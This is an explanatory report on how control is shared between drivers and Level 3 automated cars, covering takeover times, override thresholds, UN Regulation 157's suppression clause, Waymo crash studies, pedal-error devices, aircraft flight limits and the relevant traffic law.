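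Negotiators have also argued about where a driver must look to count as ready. A spring 2026 proposal divided the driver's view into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and accepted that a look at one zone might be enough in some situations. By the autumn, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council wanted a stricter check. Under their proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the user would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the change of control, and the check could cover gaze towards several areas. This would test more of what driving well requires, although a car can observe where someone looks much more easily than what they have understood.

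The same group wants the system to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over. This would help with the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues found, because the driver would not have to do everything correctly from the first moment.

### When a duty to take over makes sense

A duty to take over asks for something that the driver must be able to do. It therefore makes sense only where

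T_available > T_needed

Here T_available is the time between the takeover demand and the moment when the car can no longer cope without a human. At constant speed, it is the remaining distance divided by the speed. T_needed is the time within which nearly all potential drivers, including slow ones holding a phone, can look up, understand the scene and perform the required manoeuvre.

| Situation at 100 km/h | T_available | Does a duty make sense? |
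|---|---|---|
| Crate lands 60 m ahead | 2.2 s | No. An average driver has barely begun to respond |
| Stationary obstacle detected at 90 m | 3.2 s | No. There is time to touch the wheel but little time to look around |
| Motorway exit, demand 375 m before it | 13.5 s | Yes for most drivers, if the car can stop for the rest |
| Roadworks on the map, demand 1 km before them | 36 s | Yes, even for the slowest driver in the 2017 simulator study |

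No single value of T_needed fits every situation. Six seconds may be enough for an alert person who only has to hold the lane, while 20 may be too few for someone who must merge into heavy traffic after an hour of reading. A carmaker that based T_needed on emergency experiments would set it too low, because those experiments measure how quickly people act under pressure, and people who rush often act less well.

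A car can also lengthen T_available by slowing down. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead. At constant speed, the driver has 8.3 seconds before reaching it. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the demand, the driver has 13 seconds and the car arrives at 37 km/h, when a clumsy manoeuvre does much less harm. Regulation 157 permits this slowing during a transition demand but does not require it. Vehicles behind have to slow down too.

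At Level 3, the driver's duty to take over matters most when the system is failing slowly enough for a person to step in, or when the driver notices a problem that the car's self-checks miss. When there is plenty of time, a working car can usually stop by itself if the driver does nothing. Taking over then mainly avoids leaving a stationary car on the motorway, which would endanger its occupants and the people behind. When only immediate action would prevent a crash, the driver usually cannot be expected to react in time.

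If the criterion isn't met, the driver has no duty to take over and no one may count on them to do so, but whether they should be allowed to is a separate question. A driver who happens to look up early may still see a way out that the system has missed, and after a severe failure an unprepared human may be better than a control unit that has stopped working.

If the driver has too little time to take over, someone or something else has to be the fallback. One of the five proposers' amendments to the new United Nations rules would require a system that relies on a fallback user to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition by itself whenever there is too little time for a handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their stated aim is to avoid leaving control with a user who is unprepared and cannot take it back safely. The working group that will handle the next round of changes meets for the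 first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft proposals are due by January 2029.

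## When the driver takes control unasked

A driver who looks up before the car issues a transition demand has no duty to act but can still reach the wheel and pedals. If the driver steers or brakes before the demand, the car has to treat the input either as a decision to drive or as accidental contact, such as a knee knocking the wheel. Its sensors can measure how hard and how long the driver pushes, and where the driver's eyes and head are pointing, but not what the driver intends.

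### What counts as an override

United Nations Regulation 157 sets a separate test for each control in a Level 3 car.

| Control | What the driver has to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | Exceed a set force for a set time | Overrides the system's steering, and switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Brake pedal | Brake harder than the system, or hold the car at a standstill | Overrides the system's speed control, and switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
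| Accelerator | Press it deliberately | May override the system's speed control, within limits |
| Indicator | Switch it on deliberately | Triggers a transition demand |
| Off switch | For example, a long press or a double press, while in control of the steering | Switches the system off |

Pressing either pedal firmly enough to rule out an accidental touch also triggers a transition demand, even if the pressure is too light to override the system.

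The regulation gives no figures for the steering force or its duration. The maker chooses both thresholds and must justify them to the technical service, which tests the car for approval. Both must also vary with the driver's attentiveness. A driver counts as attentive if the system confirms that their eyes are mainly on the road ahead, their eyes are on the rear-view mirrors, or their head movements are mainly directed towards driving. The regulation doesn't specify whether attentiveness should raise or lower the thresholds, but presumably someone who is watching the road should need less force than someone who is reading.

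Drivers can add braking much more easily than they can reduce it. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the harder braking takes effect. The only pedal that could reduce the braking is the accelerator, and the regulation lets it override the system only while the system still meets all its other requirements, such as avoiding preventable collisions. This makes sense because extra braking mostly endangers the people behind, while extra speed endangers everyone ahead. In the motorway case, the car is already braking hard for the crate, so the driver can change much only by steering.

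If the override turns the system off, the car must not automatically switch to a driver-assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. The driver takes over all of the driving at once, although the car may fade out some steering support. Automatic emergency braking must stay available.

### Overriding driver assistance

With driver assistance, the human is driving the whole time, so an override needs less proof. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, defines a driver override as any action the driver takes to temporarily intervene in the assistance using the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. The definition includes no minimum force or duration.

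The difference is easy to justify. If an accidental nudge makes driver assistance release control, the driver should be watching the road and can correct the car's course, but if a Level 3 system did the same, there might be nobody steering.

In practice, the two situations are more alike than the law suggests. Regulation 171 warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, and that driver monitoring cannot directly detect whether a driver's mind is wandering. Letting drivers use the controls freely can also do harm when the driver makes a mistake, as when a Tesla driver pressed the accelerator before a fatal crash that later led to a jury trial.

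### "Override" or "deactivate"

In Regulation 157, "override" means only that the driver's input takes priority while the system is still active, and "deactivate" means switching the system off.

On 18 May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the passage of the regulation's introduction that says drivers can always override the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the change was one item in a longer list, and the British text amended a proposal from the carmakers' international association on how manufacturers and authorities should report critical incidents. The GlobalAutoRegs summary gives no reason for the change.

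The new word, "deactivate", would fit the rest of the regulation better. The introduction's current wording seems to mean that any driver input will override the system, although a light touch on the wheel does nothing and the accelerator works only within limits. "Deactivate" would mean only that the driver can switch the system off. Even that would be slightly too strong, because the car may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. The summary mentions no change to the paragraphs on thresholds, so cars would probably behave as they do now.

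The proposal has no known outcome yet. In June, it was one of four under consideration for the next supplement to the United Nations regulation. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party approved two other changes and sent them to a vote in March 2027. These cover safety management and cars that can use the system in several countries, and neither deals with the word.

Deactivation is also unresolved in Regulation 185, the wider rules for automated driving. In spring 2026, before a UN forum had approved those rules, their drafters listed deactivation among the items that needed amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

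### The trade-off in setting a threshold

A low threshold lets accidental inputs through. Suppose a driver brushes the wheel by accident 100 times for every time they mean to take over. A threshold that blocks 98 per cent of the accidental touches would still let two through for each real takeover. People in a self-driving car move about, eat and reach for things, so even a small error rate can produce many false overrides.

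A high threshold blocks or delays a driver who is right. Suppose a driver starts pulling the wheel 1.2 seconds before hitting an obstacle that the car has not detected, and the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at *a* = 5 m/s². In time *t*, the car moves sideways by ½*at*², so it could move 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane. If the car ignores the wheel until the pull has lasted half a second, only 0.7 seconds remain and it moves 1.2 metres, which may not be enough to clear the obstacle. Real cars take a moment to respond to steering, so both distances would be shorter, but the delay would still remove a larger share of the distance than of the time, because the distance grows with the square of *t*.

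How hard and how long a driver pulls on the steering wheel can show whether the movement was deliberate or an accidental knock. It is a much worse guide to whether the driver is judging well or panicking, because a frightened driver also pulls hard and holds on. Any threshold low enough to let a driver take control after correctly seeing a danger will also let a driver take control after misreading the scene.

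The attentiveness test helps only a little. In the motorway case, the driver looks up from the film and stares at the crate. Once the system confirms that gaze, it classifies the driver as attentive and may apply the easier threshold, even though the driver has not looked at the hard shoulder or the woman standing there.

Another approach is to make overrides reversible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the October 2026 amendments from Canada and its four co-proposers would require a system under the new rules to respond to a user's request to deactivate, but would let it take back full control if the user was not controlling the car safely. Negotiators have not adopted the proposal. A car that can undo a mistaken handover can have a lower threshold for accepting an override. This would work better when a driver drifts across a lane over several seconds than when a driver swerves suddenly,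 because the swerve may be over before the system can assess it.

### The Mountain View crash

How much harm it does to block an override depends on whether drivers who take over unasked usually make things better. In one well-documented case, the takeover went badly. On the morning of 19 October 2018, a test car belonging to Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, with a trained test driver at the wheel.

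Waymo described the collision in a *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a form that makers file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The Waymo car was in the second lane at about 21 mph (34 km/h). A lorry was blocking two lanes, and a car on the left began to move into the Waymo car's lane to get round the lorry. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the third lane, on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph (45 km/h) had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the Waymo car's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

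Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a post by its chief executive, reports that the test driver was concentrating on the car ahead and did not see the motorcycle. The automated system was tracking both and had correctly predicted what each would do. In the company's simulation of what would have happened without the takeover, the self-driving car slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and hit nobody.

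This account comes from the product's maker, and the post gives few details of the simulation, but it is plausible. The motorcycle was gaining on the car by only about three metres per second, so if both speeds were steady, it had been within ten metres of the car's rear for the last three seconds. Sensors covering every direction would have had time to track it. The driver would have needed to check the mirror or blind spot at the right moment, while another car was moving in from the left.

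The test driver was alert, trained and already watching the road. Looking at the road ahead would have been enough to count as attentive under Regulation 157's test. But the system had information that the driver lacked about the space the driver was steering into. The driver's fast reaction made the outcome worse because the driver steered before checking that space.

The form records the crash under "conventional mode" because the human was driving when the vehicles touched. That is accurate, but anyone who counted only crashes in self-driving mode would miss both the harm takeovers can do and the crashes they prevent.

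### What Waymo's simulations found

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all from Waymo, tried to count the prevented crashes. They studied 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. For each "disengagement", meaning any time the automated mode ended, they simulated what would have happened if the system had kept driving.

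They first ran the car's software version in simulation, using the position, speed and sensor data recorded at the disengagement. They then checked whether the car's simulated path crossed anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would react, because a real driver might have braked on seeing the Waymo behave differently. If the two still collided, they estimated how severe the impact would have been.

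More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no simulated contact, but according to the paper, only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety. The simulations found 29 contacts, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, most of them routine. The percentage is therefore little help in judging how often an operator who feared a crash was right.

The 29 simulated contacts are more informative. In 27 of them, the operator's takeover prevented a contact, or about one for every 226,000 miles. In the other two, a real contact followed the takeover, but the simulated one was moderately worse. Sixteen of the 29 were expected to cause no injury. Five were expected to deploy an airbag in at least one vehicle, and none was expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

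In four of the simulated Phoenix crashes, the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over, but in the simulation without the takeover, the system made the turn and collided. The human prevented a collision in these cases, unlike in Mountain View, where the human moved right into an overtaking motorcycle that the system had seen.

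In another case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated system detected the car and braked to a complete stop, but the car hit the Waymo at 29 mph. The human's takeover led to a better result, so a driver can be right to intervene even when the system has detected the hazard, if it responds poorly.

The study measures the benefit of takeovers better than their harm. It doesn't separately count the contacts that takeovers caused, and the Mountain View crash happened outside the area and period it covers. Schwall and colleagues also warn against applying the results to ordinary drivers. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only job was to watch the road and the system, so the researchers expected them to avoid collisions better than people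 driving normally. A driver watching a film would presumably do far worse.

In the simulations, each model of another road user produced only one response. Real people vary, so some simulated crashes might not have happened, and some harmless simulations might have ended in a crash. The software also dates from 2019, and Waymo's later systems may need fewer or different interventions by the driver.

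### Ordinary drivers on ordinary roads

The newest evidence comes from ordinary drivers using driver assistance. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 short recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds of the recordings involved factory-fitted systems, and the rest involved openpilot, a driver-assistance package that people add to their own cars. Wang and Zhou reviewed the videos and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, excluding those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

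In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. So a crash investigator who treats the switch-off as the moment the driver intervened will often put the intervention too late.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. A driver who takes over because the gap is shrinking can't stop it from shrinking at once, since braking takes time to build up, so the shorter times don't necessarily mean that drivers made things worse. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off and then recovered. It is unknown whether the system would have done better or worse, because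 nobody simulated what it would have done.

Drivers may step in when the car closes on the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver would allow. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of braking to what drivers did after taking over. The model relies on "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining distance (the inverse of time to collision). They then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the approach, while the assistance was still on. A takeover was more likely to follow when looming was greater in the real car than in the simulation.

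Drivers seem to intervene when the car approaches more aggressively than they would themselves. A more aggressive approach may mean the system has missed something, or only that it brakes later than people do. The two can look the same to the driver for a second or so, and waiting to find out uses up the time in which a takeover could help.

The 1.2 seconds also matter for design because the danger continues after a driver first touches the brake. The car should therefore not switch off all its protection at that moment.

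### When the driver is likely to do better

The evidence favours the driver most clearly when the car has not perceived the hazard. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which a car with driver assistance was programmed to hit a motorcycle from the side unless the driver intervened in time, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle and given no warning. In such a case, even a slightly wrong override may be better than none.

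The driver also needs time to act. A few seconds may be enough to brake, which rarely requires knowing much about what is alongside the car. Swerving safely takes longer because the driver has to check the space alongside first, and the Mountain View driver did not see who was there.

The human must also have been paying attention for more than a moment before intervening. Waymo's operators had been following the traffic, so they had some idea of who was around them, but a Level 3 driver may have been reading for half an hour. No comparable study has shown that such drivers do better than the system when they intervene in a sudden emergency, and the takeover times measured in simulators give little reason to expect it.

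In the motorway case, all three conditions count against the driver, because the car has detected the crate and is braking, about two seconds remain, and the driver was watching a film. They would all favour the driver if low sun had hidden the crate from the car's cameras and the driver had been watching the road and spotted it 200 metres away.

A car can estimate the time left and, roughly, how attentive the driver is, but it cannot directly check whether it has missed a hazard. An unexpected pull on the wheel may be the only sign of one. This is a reason for the car to let a deliberate input take effect by default, and to resist it only with positive evidence of danger, such as a person detected in the path of the swerve.

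## When the car may refuse the driver

Two paragraphs of United Nations Regulation 157 allow a Level 3 car to refuse its driver, although the introduction states that the driver can always override the system. Paragraph 6.3.6 lets the car reduce or suppress a driver's input that creates an imminent collision risk, and paragraph 6.2.5.3 lets it delay switching the system off during an emergency manoeuvre.

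The numbered paragraphs take priority over the introduction, which describes the regulation but sets no technical requirements. Paragraph 6.3.6 begins with "notwithstanding", so it takes precedence over the ordinary override rules. A manufacturer that builds in the refusal therefore complies, but a buyer who has read only the introduction will misunderstand what the steering wheel does in an emergency.

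### What the system must detect first

Paragraph 6.3.6 applies only when the system has detected that the driver's input is creating a risk of a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. It therefore does not let the car ignore a driver who is merely steering badly.

The braking figure delays the moment at which the car may resist the driver. Suppose there is no crate, and a drowsy driver pulls towards the hard shoulder at 100 km/h while the woman stands 90 metres ahead. The car could still stop short of her by braking at 4.3 m/s², so no collision is imminent under the definition and the paragraph does not yet apply. It applies about half a second later, once she is within 77 metres. By then, a firm pull has moved the car roughly half a metre sideways. At 130 km/h, the paragraph would apply once she is within 130 metres.

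The delayed switch-off requires only that an emergency manoeuvre is in progress, whatever the driver has done, and it does not block the wheel. In the motorway case, the car is already braking hard for the crate when the driver grips the wheel and steers. This would normally switch the system off, which would end its braking unless automatic emergency braking stepped in. If the system delays the switch-off, the car keeps braking while the driver steers, and it stops after about 60 metres whichever way it is pointing. Hard steering may lengthen the stop a little, because the tyres share their grip between braking and turning.

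So a woman standing 80 metres ahead would probably be safe even if the driver steered straight at her. If she were level with the crate or nearer, the car would also have to resist the driver's steering.

Paragraph 6.3.6, read literally, also covers the brake. A driver who brakes hard with a lorry ten metres behind may cause a collision, and the paragraph would allow the system to soften the braking. A manufacturer would have to be very sure that the system could judge both the lorry and the road ahead correctly before adding this feature.

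If the system suppresses the driver's steering input, it stays on and keeps driving as if nobody had touched the wheel. The clause on switching the system off with the pedals has no matching exception for suppressed input.

In a joint report, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales recorded concerns that the person in the driving seat might intervene unnecessarily or without enough thought. They suggested checking the person's gaze and head movement and requiring a minimum steering force. Although they discussed "dangerous" interventions, their formal recommendation covers only unwitting ones, so stopping a deliberate swerve would require a rule like paragraph 6.3.6.

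Work on the newer United Nations rules for automated driving has also covered this point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), an entry for a consolidated draft of these rules from May 2025, lists a separate proposal to amend the provision on "suppression of controls".

### Systems that already resist the driver

Many new cars already have devices that briefly act against the driver. The table ranks them by how strongly they resist, from a speed limiter that the driver can override by pressing the accelerator harder to the Level 3 provision, which specifies no way to override it. The figures for speed assistance and emergency braking come from *General Safety Regulation* (Hynd, 2025), a summary of the European requirements by the chief scientist of TRL, a British transport research company. The lane-keeping figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646*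 (2021).

| System | Trigger | Threshold | How the driver prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent speed assistance | The car exceeds the speed limit | Works above 20 km/h | Presses the accelerator harder |
| Emergency lane keeping | The car drifts over a solid line | Must stop the tyre going more than 0.3 m past the line, at 70 to 130 km/h | Turns the wheel; this must take no more than 50 N |
| Automatic emergency braking | A frontal collision is imminent | Brakes at 5.0 m/s² or more; works from 10 km/h for cars and 20 km/h for pedestrians and cyclists, up to 60 km/h | Floors the accelerator ("kick-down") or uses the indicator |
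| Electronic stability control | The car turns more or less sharply than the driver is steering | In a test swerve, rotation must fall to 35% of its peak within one second of the steering ending | Cannot override it by steering harder; some cars have an off switch |
| Pedal-error control (Regulation 175) | The driver floors the accelerator close to an obstacle | From standstill, no collision, or an impact at 8 km/h or less and at least 30% slower than without the device | Switches it off beforehand, where the car allows this |
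| Level 3 suppression (Regulation 157) | The driver's input creates an imminent collision risk | Braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision | No means specified while the risk lasts |

Speed assistance can either just warn the driver or slow the car, mainly by cutting engine power. Hynd notes that it has to identify the speed limit correctly over at least 90 per cent of a 400-kilometre test drive. Since a system can pass the test while being wrong for 40 of those kilometres, the driver should be able to override it easily.

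Emergency lane keeping resists the driver a little more. Its limit of 50 newtons is roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag, which most adults can do with one hand. Systems that steer by braking individual wheels must not require the driver to turn the steering wheel more than 25 degrees to override them. Switching the system off takes two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button, and it comes back on the next time the car starts.

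The European Commission requires only a warning at dashed lines, which drivers may lawfully cross. It reasons that current technology struggles to tell whether such a crossing is deliberate, and that drivers annoyed by needless corrections may switch the system off. A system that refuses the driver too often may therefore protect fewer people than a more lenient one.

The lane-keeping requirement also covers only slow drifts, at up to half a metre per second sideways. A swerve at 5 m/s² passes that speed in a tenth of a second, so the device would not be required to stop the driver in the motorway case. Makers may also suspend the device while a Level 3 system is steering.

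Automatic emergency braking acts when delay would do more harm than braking. It should warn the driver about 0.8 seconds before braking, if feasible. According to Hynd's summary, it should prevent collisions at speeds up to about 40 km/h and cut the impact speed from 60 km/h to about 35 km/h, which removes about two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy. Flooring the accelerator or using the indicator cancels the braking because either action suggests that the driver has seen the danger and has another plan.

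Stability control is harder to rank. It brakes individual wheels when the car starts to spin or slide wide, and the driver cannot cancel this with force on the steering wheel. But it uses the steering wheel's angle to estimate where the driver wants to go, and it helps the car follow that course. On a slippery road, it would do this even if the driver were steering at a pedestrian.

These requirements change often. According to the Council of the EU, the regulations on stability control, emergency braking and Level 3 systems were all listed for possible amendment at the United Nations vehicle forum in June 2026.

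### When full throttle counts as a mistake

Regulation 175 deals with drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that Japan proposed it because older drivers there are eight times more likely than others to make this mistake. In British crash data, seven out of eight such incidents involved cars with automatic transmissions. The regulation came into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

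In the test, the car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and someone presses the accelerator to the floor. From 1.5 metres, a car that accelerates at 4 m/s² would hit the obstacle at about 12.5 km/h. A 30 per cent reduction would leave 8.7 km/h, so the absolute limit of 8 km/h is the stricter rule. From 1.0 metre, the car would hit at 10.2 km/h, and the 30 per cent rule is stricter because it allows at most 7.1 km/h.

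An amendment added pedestrians to the obstacles covered by the rule, previously only vehicles and walls, and extended the rule to light goods vehicles. It also added a test in which the car is already creeping forward. This test is less demanding, because the device need only prevent the collision or begin suppressing the acceleration by the moment of impact. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) summarizes these requirements in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026). Japan will apply the amended rule to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032.

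Japan will require the original version earlier, from September 2028 for new domestic models and a year later for imports. South Korea has proposed requiring such devices in passenger cars from January 2029 and in light vans and trucks a year later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

One set of rules treats kick-down (pressing the accelerator to the floor) at 50 km/h as a sign to the emergency braking system that the driver is aware of the danger, while the other treats it a metre from a wall as evidence that the driver has confused the pedals. The difference is reasonable, since hardly anyone has a good reason to accelerate fully towards a wall from a standstill.

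Occasionally a driver has a good reason to push forward. A driver might be stopped on a level crossing, close behind another car, with a train approaching. Pushing the other car forward could save a life, but the pedal-error device would resist it. Such cases are rare, and in an ordinary car park a wrong refusal delays the driver by a few seconds. The car is stationary or barely moving, and the driver can release the pedal, look round and try again.

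Paragraph 6.3.6 is the riskiest entry in the table because it permits the strongest refusal at speeds where a mistaken one could kill. If a Level 3 car wrongly suppresses a swerve at 100 km/h, the driver has no time to try again.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether an aircraft should be able to refuse its pilot's commands. The Airbus A320 has hard limits, which the pilot cannot override while the flight computers are working normally. However far the pilot moves the sidestick, the aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees or, with its flaps retracted, exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity. The Boeing 777 has a soft limit on banking. Its control wheel becomes heavier beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who keeps turning it can bank more steeply.

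Emergency lane keeping is a soft limit in this sense. Regulation 157 permits both soft and hard limits, since it allows a car either to reduce the driver's steering input, which can leave the driver some control, or to suppress it, which leaves none.

Hard limits free the pilot from judging how hard the aircraft can safely maneuver. A crew about to hit a hillside can pull the sidestick fully back at once and rely on the computers to prevent a stall. But the computers need correct data. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 off Western Australia pitched down twice, injuring more than a hundred people, after its flight computers acted on false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the captain pulled back on his sidestick, the aircraft at first did not respond.

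People who favour soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about five times gravity, well beyond what the design allowed, and landed the damaged aircraft. A strict limit of 2.5 times gravity might have prevented that recovery, though a computer that limited the aircraft's movements might have prevented the dive itself.

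The comparison with cars fails in an important respect, because the Airbus limits govern how sharply the aircraft manoeuvres and barely restrict where it goes. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The flight limits did not stop the descent because the aircraft stayed within them. Their closest equivalent in a car is stability control. A car that refuses to steer towards a woman on the hard shoulder restricts the driver's choice of direction, which Airbus's hard limits were never designed to do.

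To refuse in that way, the car also has to recognise a stranger, predict where she will move and work out where the driver's steering would lead. An aircraft only has to measure its own speed, bank and acceleration, and the Qantas case shows that even these simpler measurements can go wrong.

Both crews also had more time than a driver would, because their aircraft were high enough for them to try something, see the result and try again. Pilots train in simulators for the moment when the computers drop some of their protections, while a car owner may not discover the limit on the steering wheel until the emergency.

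### The legal claim to an override

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which underlies the traffic law of many countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. This seems to give drivers a strong claim to an override, but an amendment in force since March 2016 weakens that claim. Under Article 8(5bis), a system that influences how a vehicle is driven is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the relevant international technical rules. A system that does not meet them is compatible if the driver can override it or switch it off.

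An override is therefore only one way to satisfy the convention. A Level 3 system can also satisfy it by meeting the technical rules in Regulation 157, even if the system sometimes suppresses the driver's input.

Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement to have a driver as satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical rules and with domestic law on how such vehicles operate. It contains no right to an override, and it has effect only in the territory of the country whose rules apply. The United Nations memorandum that proposed the article describes this "deeming" as a way to allow automated driving while respecting the convention's substantive requirements.

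German law gives the driver more control. Section 1a of the Road Traffic Act requires that the driver be able to manually override or deactivate a highly or fully automated driving function "at any time". The section also requires the function to meet the applicable international rules or hold a suitable type approval.

Under Regulation 157, the car may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre as well as suppress the driver's steering. For a second or two the driver may be unable to steer or switch the system off, so the word "or" does not settle whether the section conflicts with the regulation. Read strictly, "at any time" rules out even this short delay. A court could instead read the section as protecting the driver's power to take over the driving, but not a power to cause a collision in the next second. German regulators approved a Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system under Regulation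 157 in December 2021, but this does not answer the question, because a car can be approved without using suppression.

German law lets the driver override the system and sometimes requires it. The driver may look away but must stay ready to notice what is happening, and must take over when prompted or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The driver can fulfil this duty only if the car gives up control.

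The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart rejected this kind of duty. They thought a driver who was not concentrating was unlikely to notice a missed road sign, and that such duties could shift blame from the system to the human. They also doubted that drivers should have to respond to a burst tyre, as the SAE engineering standard expects at Level 3. Even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard, and the commissions expected an automated system to cope better. They concluded that a self-driving feature must be safe enough even if the human responds only to a clear and timely transition demand.

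If a system meets that standard, the driver no longer needs an override to fulfil a duty. The remaining reasons for an override would be to catch the system's mistakes or to respect the driver's wish to decide.

### Cars without driver controls

If a car has no steering wheel or pedals, the driver cannot override it at any point in the journey. A maker cannot build a Level 3 car this way, because Level 3 requires a human who is ready to take over.

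German rules introduced in 2021 require driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who takes on part of the driver's power. The supervisor can deactivate the automated function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but does not steer and may be in a control room. If the vehicle fails to detect a motorcycle two seconds away, the supervisor can do very little.

Vehicle standards also assume a driver. The new United Nations framework came with amendments that adapt about 90 existing regulations to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

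The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, so the main obstacle there is federal vehicle standards. The standard for car brakes, for example, has long required a foot control. Testing is also a problem, because a procedure that requires a test driver to press a pedal cannot work in a car without one. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked for comments on how to test such vehicles and verify that they comply with its crash-avoidance standards. Proposals in June and July 2026 would drop the requirements for driver controls in these cars.

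Dropping a requirement for driver controls lets makers leave them out but does not force them to. Leaving them out prevents harmful takeovers, such as the one in Mountain View, but also useful ones, such as those in Waymo's Phoenix study. Without controls, the software in Phoenix would have had to avoid those contacts by itself. Newer software may need less help, but a maker that wants to remove the pedals should be able to show that its software does.

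Passengers still need a way to stop the car. During the British consultation, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders gave the example of a small fire inside the vehicle that does not immediately affect the automated system. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission accepted that the people on board should respond, and did not count this as driving. In a car without pedals, passengers would depend on the emergency stop.

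## Decision rules for allocating control

United Nations Regulation 157 lets a Level 3 car resist a driver's input if it creates an imminent collision risk. The regulation gives carmakers no method for comparing the driver's risk with a bystander's, or for accounting for the chance that the car has misread the scene. A decision rule would fill that gap by using the car's measurements to choose between the driver's input and the system's.

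Researchers have based rules for allocating control on error rates, moral duties and degrees of risk. Most of these rules assume that a human is driving and set out when the car may step in, but the same question arises at Level 3 as soon as the driver pulls the wheel.

### Error rates

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that a machine must sometimes take authority without asking, because people have limited time and attention. A driver may fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car in front slows sharply, or do something harmful, such as changing lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) calls these omission-like and commission-like errors. Steering towards the woman on the hard shoulder is a commission-like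 error.

The model keeps the facts apart from the computer's judgement of them, which it puts in quotation marks.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U or S | The traffic situation really is unsafe, or safe |
| "U" or "S" | The computer judges it unsafe, or safe |
| A or NA | The driver really is acting, or not acting |
| "A" or "NA" | The computer judges that the driver is acting, or not acting |

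P("U"|S) is the probability of a false alarm, in which the computer judges a safe situation to be unsafe. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises a real danger.

For a driver who has failed to brake, the computer checks the traffic first and then the driver. It steps in only if it finds "U" and "NA". If the situation really is unsafe and the driver really is doing nothing, the chances of preventing the accident are:

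- with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts | warning)
- with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The last factor in the first line cannot exceed 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does.

For a harmful action, the computer works in the opposite order. It detects what the driver is doing and then checks whether the traffic makes that safe. It can warn the driver, stiffen the wheel so that the driver has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore the steering for a while (hard protection). Regulation 157 permits both kinds of protection. If the action really is unsafe, the chances of preventing the accident are:

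- with hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)
- with soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | stiff wheel)
- with a warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | warning)

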